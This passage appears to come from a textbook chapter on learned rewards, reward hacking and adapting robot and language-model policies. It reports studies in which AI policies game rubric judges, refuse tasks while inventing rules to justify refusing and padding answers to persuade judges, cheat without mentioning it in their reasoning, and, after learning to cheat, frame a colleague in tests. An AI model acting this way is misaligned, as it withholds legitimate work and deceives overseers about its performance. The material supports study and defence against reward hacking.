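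Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, base the reward on the probability that the current attempt will succeed, which means the same thing in every task. Their model, eVTA0, takes the instruction and the last few camera images as input. It learns from a policy's own successes and failures, with a label only at the end of each run. The training target for the last moment is the actual outcome. For each earlier moment, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes for the next moment, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the run. During policy training, the reward is the probability minus 1, because otherwise a robot could collect more reward by taking longer.

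Learning from failures made a difference. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer, a reward model that learns mainly from demonstrations, on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. It then followed progress in successful LIBERO runs better than eVTA0 did (0.98 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers played the runs backwards, so that the reward should have fallen, Robometer scored 0.61 and eVTA0 0.77. On the longest tasks, reinforcement learning with eVTA0 raised the policy's success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8. Wu and colleagues link this to Robometer's weaker scores on runs that include failures. A reward model that has seen only successful runs may not recognise failures, which are common while a policy is training.

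However, eVTA0 had been trained on every LIBERO task in the test, so these results cover new attempts at known tasks and do not show whether the reward generalises to new tasks. The reward also depends on the policy that supplied the runs. After dropping a cup, a weak policy may have a 90% chance of failure, while one that can pick the cup up again may have a 20% chance. Like the advantage in the blocked warehouse, a success probability depends on both the policy and the environment, so it needs new data when either changes. In tests on a real arm, the team updated eVTA0 once between two rounds of policy training. The robot then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts at two tasks, compared with 75 when it used a reward model trained only once on the same amount of data. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

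### A test plan

Suppose the medical chatbot's designer can ask 10 doctors to judge answers to 12 kinds of request at five levels of difficulty. She should decide what to hold out before the doctors start judging, because afterwards she may be tempted to hold out whatever the reward handles well.

1. Keep three kinds of request, two doctors and the hardest level out of training. If the judgements are spread evenly, this leaves 48% of them (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it is worth collecting fewer in the held-out groups.
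2. Change one thing at a time. Test new prompts, new doctors, new kinds of request and the hardest level separately, then all together. If everything changes at once, nobody can tell what caused a failure.
3. Have two doctors judge every test pair, and record how often they agree.
4. Take the answers from the policy that is about to be trained, including its bad ones.
5. Add pairs that separate quality from length, confidence and anything else that went with it in training.
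6. Add cases where circumstances have changed, such as new guidance on doses, and check that the old correct answer no longer wins.
7. Score a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer, on the same pairs.

These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Test set | Two doctors agree | The reward agrees with a doctor | The longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 80% | 78% | 60% |
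| New doctors | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| New kinds of request | 79% | 61% | 60% |
| Hardest level | 64% | 62% | 54% |

The reward is almost equally accurate on new kinds of request and on the hardest level, but it clearly fails only on the new kinds of request. Doctors agree with one another on those requests, yet the reward does no better than a rule based on length. On the hardest level, the reward's judgements match a doctor's nearly as often as another doctor's would, so more training on the same judgements is unlikely to help much. The designer should instead find out why the doctors disagree, perhaps by adding missing details to the prompts.

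With 400 pairs in each set, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. It is wider for new kinds of request, because those 400 pairs cover only three kinds. If the reward had passed on those three, the designer would have had reason to test a few more kinds before relying on it. Since it failed, she should collect comparisons on a wider range of requests and hold out three different kinds for the next test.

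## Training against a learned reward without exploiting it

A reward can pass every test before training and still fail during it. The tests use a sample of outputs, whereas training selects for the highest-scoring outputs, and some of those score highly only because of errors in the reward.

Suppose one in every thousand of the medical chatbot's replies is fluent and confident but gives a dangerous dose, and the reward model scores these replies 10. It scores all other replies correctly, at 9 or below. The reward model is right 99.9% of the time, and a check of 100 random replies would miss the fault nine times in ten. If the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt and sends the one with the highest score, it sends a dangerous one 1.6% of the time with 16 replies and 63% of the time with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make dangerous replies just as common with far fewer replies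 per prompt, because training on each one that turns up makes the next more likely.

Milder errors do less damage, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out. If a score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

expected true gain = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

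If the true reward and the error have equal variances, a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. A higher score still means a better reply on average. The true reward can fall only with a different kind of error, such as the rare large errors in the example.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Overoptimisation* means training against a reward for so long that the true reward falls. Measuring when this starts takes more human judgements than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of the experts. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and measured the true reward with the large one.

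The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n selection*, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from the ordinary policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is neither the expert's reliability nor the price of a KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

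| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 answers give 90% of the best possible result with about a ninth of the computation, so there is little reason to go near the peak. Choosing n somewhat too large also does fairly little harm in best-of-n selection, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

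For reinforcement learning the curve has a different form, with its own constants:

true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same true reward, and its true reward began to fall at a higher divergence. A safe divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run can quickly pass the point of peak true reward.

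Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to results already seen. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

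The curves show how far a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same family. People may disagree with both models, so performance as judged by a human expert could peak earlier.

### What later work confirms and limits

DPO has no separate reward model, but policies trained with it and similar methods also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than any exact formula. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the problem.

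Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so even a learner that knew which of those was best could gain only as much as the best of 2M random draws. The best of many draws from a bell curve grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain.

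Under this rule, the achievable gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 41%. A designer with ten times the comparisons can allow only about 2.3 more nats. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the expert and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the theory gives an upper limit that levels off, so it indicates when to stop training but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls if training continues. It also assumes that nobody used knowledge of which answers are good to choose the pairs.

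### Weak judges, strong judges and incomplete rubrics

Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a policy can exploit either the judge that applies the rubric or the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

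Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of these runs, the policy was mostly learning to benefit from the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

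On HealthBench, which played no part in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted only some of them.
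- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer merely implied.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

A criterion such as "asks the child's age and weight" invites the commonest mistake, and splitting it in two is a cheap precaution.

A better judge does not make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91.

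The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight depended on whether an answer contained something, and under 9% on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. Adding a fact, disclaimer or heading could therefore earn points and seldom lost any. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they had only one training run per setting and no human graders. Still, model judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter answers from the untrained model is harder to dismiss as bias.

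### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which biases a judge has or when the policy discovered them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers could then track the score with and without the bonus.

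They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two runs (blessings in instruction following and the layout in health), perhaps because those features are so rare in those tasks.

How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on whether the feature already went with good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise the ratio was just over a half, and the policy took 460 steps or more to exploit it. For the other features it exploited, the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the policy took at most 301 steps. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense, because training reinforces a feature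 from the start if good answers often contain it. The pairs that the designer made before training to separate quality from the features that usually accompany it are therefore also a guide to where hacking is likely to begin.

Some features were also harder to produce than others. When asked directly for each one, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread much more slowly than the others once the policy had discovered it.

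Reward hacking harmed the model, but the harm did not always show on a general test. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. On Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a model, some of the policies that hacked the reward did as well as before or slightly better.

### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before scoring should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as the expert. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, either directly or after reasoning, and then used those models as judges during training.

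Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly eventually exploited it, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the exploitation. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the expert model raised its agreement with the expert from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but did not prevent the policy from exploiting it.

With reasoning judges, the policies kept improving even by the expert model's own scores. But in all of the roughly 100 examples the researchers inspected, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing the tasks. It refused them, invented a rule to justify the refusal and added text designed to persuade a judge that the answer was good. Changing the expert model's instructions to warn against the trick did not work.

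The same trick also fooled a second judge, GPT-4.1, which like GPT-OSS-120B is an OpenAI model. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, a small model that declined to write, above Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other base models did not do nearly as well there, so this result is not inevitable.

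How the judges learned to reason may explain this. These policies came from training against judges that had copied the expert model's chains of reasoning, and probably its weaknesses too. Judges that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone gave the usual result, in which the policy exploits only the judge it was trained against.

The experiment suggests that judges should not be chosen on their agreement with the expert model alone. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached an agreement of 89.3, hardly better than the 87.8 of the larger judge that scored directly. That small gap did not predict how differently the policies trained against the two judges would behave.

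### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual first defence is a KL penalty, which needs only a copy of the starting policy and discourages answers that policy rarely gave. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving a dangerous reply one time in a thousand, and that this reply scores 10 while its ordinary replies all score 5. With a weight of 2 on the KL divergence, the best policy under the penalty gives the dangerous reply 1.2% of the time. This rises to 13% with a weight of 1 and 96% with a weight of 0.5.

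A large penalty also holds back real improvements, because it applies to good and bad changes alike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the effect of stopping early. At any given divergence, the true reward was the same with or without it, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty did not prevent hacking. It is best used to slow hacking so that the other checks have time to work.

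### Stopping on fresh expert labels

Designers can use an outside measure to decide when to stop training, since the score used in training keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Suppose doctors periodically compare the current policy's replies to 400 new prompts with those of the best earlier version. At a minute per comparison, each check takes just under seven hours of their time and has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the new version wins only 42% of comparisons, the designer should go back to the earlier one. If it wins 49%, another few hundred training steps are unlikely to be worth the risk.

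The labels have to be fresh because the policy's answers change. A stronger judge can do most of the checks to save the doctors' time. At Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) ran such checks every 20 steps, using a judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Such a judge would be too expensive for scoring every answer but is affordable for occasional checks. Given Liu and colleagues' results, though, it would be unwise to rely on a judge without having people read some of the answers.

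### Using several judges

If three judges make independent mistakes and a given trick fools each of them 20% of the time, it fools all three less than 1% of the time. The designer can use this by taking the lowest score rather than the average. An answer with scores of 9, 9 and 3 then gets a 3, whereas its average of 7 may still be enough to reinforce it.

In practice, judges share mistakes, as the answers that fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 show. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues cite, concluded that using groups of reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Judges from different companies, with different instructions, are more likely than three copies of one model to disagree when one of them is fooled.

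Each extra judge adds its full computing load. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a single reasoning judge needed as many processors as the policy, 32 each, for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them singly. A designer using a weak judge should probably switch to one strong judge before adding more weak ones, since in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs that change alone cut the share of new credits that were false from as much as 65% to at most 21%.

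### Refreshing the reward

When a check reveals that the policy has learned a trick to exploit the reward, the designer can stop training and keep the best policy so far, but improving it further requires a better reward. She can have experts judge the current policy's highest-scoring answers, add these judgements to the old ones and retrain the reward model. If the reward comes from a rubric, she can add the missing criterion. Resuming training from a version of the policy that had not yet learned the trick is usually safer.

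Fresh comparisons probably help more than Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests, because their limit assumes that the pairs were chosen without regard to where the reward is wrong. Training makes the replies that the reward wrongly favours more common, so fresh comparisons are more likely to reveal the reward's errors. Before training, a sample of 100 chatbot replies would include a dangerous one only about 10% of the time. Once the policy gives dangerous replies 13% of the time, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include several.

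There is less direct evidence for this defence than for the others. The Pong policy, trained without fresh comparisons, learned to avoid losing but not to score. RARO lost accuracy without its replay buffer, which is a reason to keep the old examples when adding new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues list updating rubrics during training as a next step but did not test it.

### Varying the criteria

A policy can easily learn to exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. If an opening summary in bullet points satisfies "well organised", the policy can use one in every answer, whatever the question. Yang and colleagues' method, rubric dropout, leaves a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the score at every step, but always keeps at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole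 rubric, so the method needs no extra requests.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600 on questions outside the training data.

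| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores and only modestly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, and the smallest model gained nothing from leaving out half. Each condition was run only once, so the small differences may be chance.

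Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and gave better results in both fields at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced a medical score of 27.0%, lower than with no intervention, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was already exploiting.

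Dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric, so the padded reply that recommends hourly paracetamol would still win under most random selections of the doctor's original three criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs defects in the rubric before training, and describes this as a complement to dropout.

### Warning signs

The designer has to record most of these from the start, since they depend on comparing late outputs with early ones.

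| Sign | How to look for it | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while an outside score stalls or falls | Grade the same outputs both ways every 20 to 25 steps | The gap grew from 29 to 44 points in Yang and colleagues' medical run |
| Outside judges reject newly met criteria | Check the criteria that the training judge has just begun to accept | Rejections rose from 39% to 65% in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run |
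| One feature spreads among the top-scoring outputs | Count length, headings, stock phrases and self-praise | Most planted features in Wang and colleagues' runs spread by at least 40% within 100 steps |
| Outputs become alike | Track the entropy of the policy and read a sample | In Yang and colleagues' science run, every late answer reached the length limit |
| The score jumps after a long period of slow progress | Read outputs from just before and after the jump | Liu and colleagues saw this after 700 to 1,000 steps |

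One judge may be stricter than another, so a constant gap between their scores is not a warning sign. But a fixed bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Errors that change as the policy changes could, which is a reason to read the outputs before deciding which judge to trust.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers with access to the rubric, and the measure is how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. When it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. However, because the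 measure depends on the rubric, it cannot detect failures to meet requirements that the rubric omits.

Models can help read the logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this and tested it on six runs, each with a single planted bias. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but isn't told what the bias is. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesises what has changed and narrows down when the change began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the change began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Real runs are harder than these, which had only one planted bias each.

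### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It also reported remedies, including more varied safety training. Outsiders could not check these results directly, because neither the environments nor the models are public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned about the possible cheats either from a prompt that forbade cheating or from about 70,000 invented documents. All four learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty when given the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone.

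Cheating did not consistently spread to other behaviour. Among the models that learned to cheat from documents, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time in one run. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model clearly misbehaved more than a copy trained with the cheats disabled, but the difference was less certain for the 7-billion-parameter model. In two of the four models, training on the documents had raised the rate before any reinforcement learning. The replication supports the claim that cheating can spread, but not that it usually does. Golechha and colleagues also found that a model with a higher KL penalty was more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a designer who uses a penalty cannot rely on the written reasoning to reveal hacking.

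A narrower kind of spread, from one exploit to another, may be more common. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checks. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models more often used exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen models did so only when asked. Closing each loophole as it appears may therefore not be enough for some models, and a version that has learned one exploit is a poor starting point for further training.

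## Adapting an existing policy to new circumstances

Sooner or later, a policy that works well meets conditions it didn't train for. The warehouse cart gets a heavier load, the clinic changes its guidance, or the customer wants something else. Training a new policy from the beginning would throw away skills that still apply, so it makes sense to do what an apprentice does in a new workshop:

1. Notice that circumstances differ.
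2. Identify what changed.
3. Decide what to reuse.
4. Get a little expert help with the rest.
5. Update the policy.
6. Test the old skills again, as well as the new one.

### Finding out what changed

The simplest sign of a change is a rise in failures. Suppose the cart normally fails on 2% of trips and then fails on 5 trips out of 50. At the normal rate, five or more failures in 50 trips would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the designer should investigate. But a failure count helps only while the definition of failure still holds. If quiet now matters more than speed in the warehouse, the count stays the same, and the designer will learn of the change only when somebody complains.

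Comparing new recordings with old ones helps to identify what changed. If the cart's usual actions have different results, the dynamics or the body has changed. If the cart takes unusual actions in a familiar place, the inputs have probably changed, perhaps because somebody moved a camera. If the actions and results are both the same as before, people are either asking for a new task or judging the old one by a new standard.

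| What changed | Invented example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The cart carries a heavier load and takes longer to stop | Both the policy, as a starting point, and the reward |
| Body | A walking robot replaces the wheeled cart | The reward, if it scores results and not wheel movements |
| Inputs | The new camera sits lower than the old one | The policy as a starting point, and the reward too unless it also uses the camera |
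| Task | The medical chatbot has to answer questions about burns | The policy as a starting point, and the general part of the reward |
| Goal | The warehouse wants quiet carts, even if they are slower | The policy as a starting point |
| Body, task and goal | The cart's software moves to a robot that picks fruit | Probably neither |

These are guesses, but they are easy to test by running the old policy a few dozen times under the new conditions and having an expert check whether the old reward ranks the results correctly. A policy that succeeds one time in three is a good starting point for trial and error, while one that never succeeds needs demonstrations first.

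The kind of change also determines what help to ask for. After a change in dynamics, an expert can take over where the policy now fails. After a change of goal, an expert has to judge results again, because the old data doesn't show the new preference. A change of inputs, such as a new camera, may need no expert. If the old and new cameras run side by side for a day, the actions the old policy chooses from the old images can serve as training targets for the new images.

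### Four ways to update a policy

The quickest way to adapt a language model is to put a few demonstrations in the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model's parameters don't change, so the designer can undo the adaptation by deleting the demonstrations. But every request must include the demonstrations. Five demonstrations of 600 tokens each add 3,000 tokens to every request, or 300 million tokens over 100,000 requests.

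Fine-tuning on the demonstrations stores what they teach in the parameters, so the designer pays for it once. A few demonstrations are often enough to get started but not enough for reliable work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, gave robots a small set of demonstrations for each of seven tasks. Behaviour cloning on these succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. The robots then improved to 81% with no further expert actions, by working out corrections for their own failures:

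1. The program takes a moment from a failed attempt and looks for a similar moment in a successful one. If it finds nothing close enough, it skips the failure.
2. The policy proposes several actions for the failed moment, each steered part of the way towards what it would do in the successful one.
3. One model predicts what each action would lead to, and another estimates how close that result is to success.
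4. The action with the best estimate becomes a training target.

Both models learned mainly from videos of people handling objects and then from the robots' own attempts. Their predictions can be wrong, but the robots recovered from failures when they carried out the proposed corrections. This is direct evidence that many of the corrections were sound.

The designer can also leave the old policy alone and train a small *residual policy* to correct it:

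action = old policy's action + correction

The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with its old behaviour, and a fixed limit keeps the correction small. A small correction is enough if a heavier cart needs to brake half a metre sooner, but not if the cart needs to turn round and take another aisle. Switching the correction off restores the old policy exactly.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a residual method called RLT on five tasks for two-armed robots. A single robot practised each task for about 30 to 100 attempts, with some human corrections. The average success rate rose from 81% to 85%. Most of the gain came from one task, plugging in a phone charger, where success rose from 60.0% to 75.8%. Success fell slightly on two tasks.

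If the old reward still applies, the designer can also run reinforcement learning again under the new conditions. The simulated robot with two disabled legs learned to crawl this way, using a reward learned on a robot whose legs all worked. Retraining can find behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, such as crawling, but it needs many attempts and a safe place to make them. The policy may also learn to exploit errors in the old reward, so the designer has to check for reward hacking again.

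### Learning from advice in words

Sometimes an expert can describe the change in a sentence. The doctor might tell the chatbot, "If the baby is under three months old, send the parents to a doctor before you discuss anything else." The designer can put this sentence in the model's context, but after a year there may be 200 such sentences, some of them contradictory, and the model has to process them all before every reply.

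*Self-distillation* moves the advice from the context into the parameters. Distillation in general trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a stronger model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context:

1. The student answers a prompt without the advice.
2. The teacher, which has the advice, goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
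3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. When the student behaves as if it had the advice, the designer deletes the advice.

Suppose that, when asked about a fever, the student begins by asking the child's age 10% of the time and the teacher does so 70% of the time. Training moves the student towards 70%. Training barely changes how the student answers a question about a sprained ankle, because the advice has almost no effect on the teacher's answer. Because the student writes the answers, it also gets guidance on what to do after its own mistakes, as a policy does under DAgger.

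A demonstration or a critique of a finished answer can replace general advice. In every case, the student can learn only as much as the model understood when it had the information in front of it. If the model reads "under three months" as "under three years", training will make this misreading permanent. The doctor should therefore read some of the teacher's answers before training starts.

### The 2026 results on new skills and forgetting

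Training on a new task can damage old skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) present Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which shows the teacher an expert's demonstration. In tests on new skills and new knowledge, SDFT gave higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary fine-tuning and caused substantially less forgetting. When they trained one model on several skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones.

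*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious and reports that such methods "have claimed" near-seamless learning without forgetting. It also describes a related method, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees privileged information such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. This method needs an answer key, whereas SDFT needs only demonstrations.

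*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a method called SDPO, then tested it on instruction following, open-ended chat and general knowledge. SDPO struck a better balance between learning the new skill and keeping old ones than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's successful answers improved its programming much less than SDPO did and caused more forgetting.

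This last comparison is informative because the teacher's knowledge came from the same model in both cases. The main difference is that SDPO trained the student on text the student wrote, while fine-tuning used text the teacher wrote. However, the fine-tuning answers all came from the initial teacher, so they could not benefit from anything the model learned later, which may explain part of the gap. Results on programming problems and demonstrations are also only indirect evidence of how well a model would absorb a doctor's advice.

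### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why a policy forgets less when it learns from its own outputs. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and robot policies. When both did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Their "razor" is that, among all the ways to solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning is biased toward those closest to the original policy.

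To see where this preference comes from, suppose the chatbot answers a new kind of question correctly half the time, with a short correct answer in 40% of cases and a long correct answer in 10%.

| | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| After reinforcing its own correct answers | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
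| After copying an expert who always writes at length | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained policies always answer correctly, but the one fine-tuned on the expert's answers has moved more than three times as far from the original policy. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy already gives, so it removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones the same. Fine-tuning moves the policy towards whatever the expert wrote, even if the policy already had an equally good answer.

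*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across several kinds of training, and calls it surprising that a measurement on the new task predicts losses on old ones. A designer can calculate this divergence even without the old training data. If forgetting depends on the distance from the original policy, choosing demonstrations that resemble the policy's own correct answers should also help. However, some new skills require a large change, and no method can teach them while keeping the policy close to the original.

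The KL divergence indicates roughly how much a model will forget but not which skills it will lose, so the designer still has to test the old skills. If an update makes an old skill fail one time in ten, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) of seeing no failures in 20 trials, and a 0.5% chance in 50. If a skill has declined, she can return to the earlier version and train for fewer steps, mix in examples of the old skill, or put the new behaviour in a separate residual policy.

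### RECAP: learning from practice and corrections

Robots give the clearest recent examples of the whole procedure. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The policy first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand. After that, the team repeats the following loop:

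1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
2. In some attempts, an expert takes over when things go wrong, as in HG-DAgger.
3. A second network, the *value function*, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty.
4. The program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each short stretch of actions, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.
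5. It marks a stretch "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. It always marks the expert's corrections positive.
6. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the mark as part of its input.
7. In use, the input always says "positive".

The advantage of a stretch of actions is

rewards during the stretch + value after it − value before it

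Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making coffee is 100 steps from success, a value of −100. Ten steps later, it predicts that 80 remain. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has saved ten steps. If the robot instead drops the cup and needs 150 more steps, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60.

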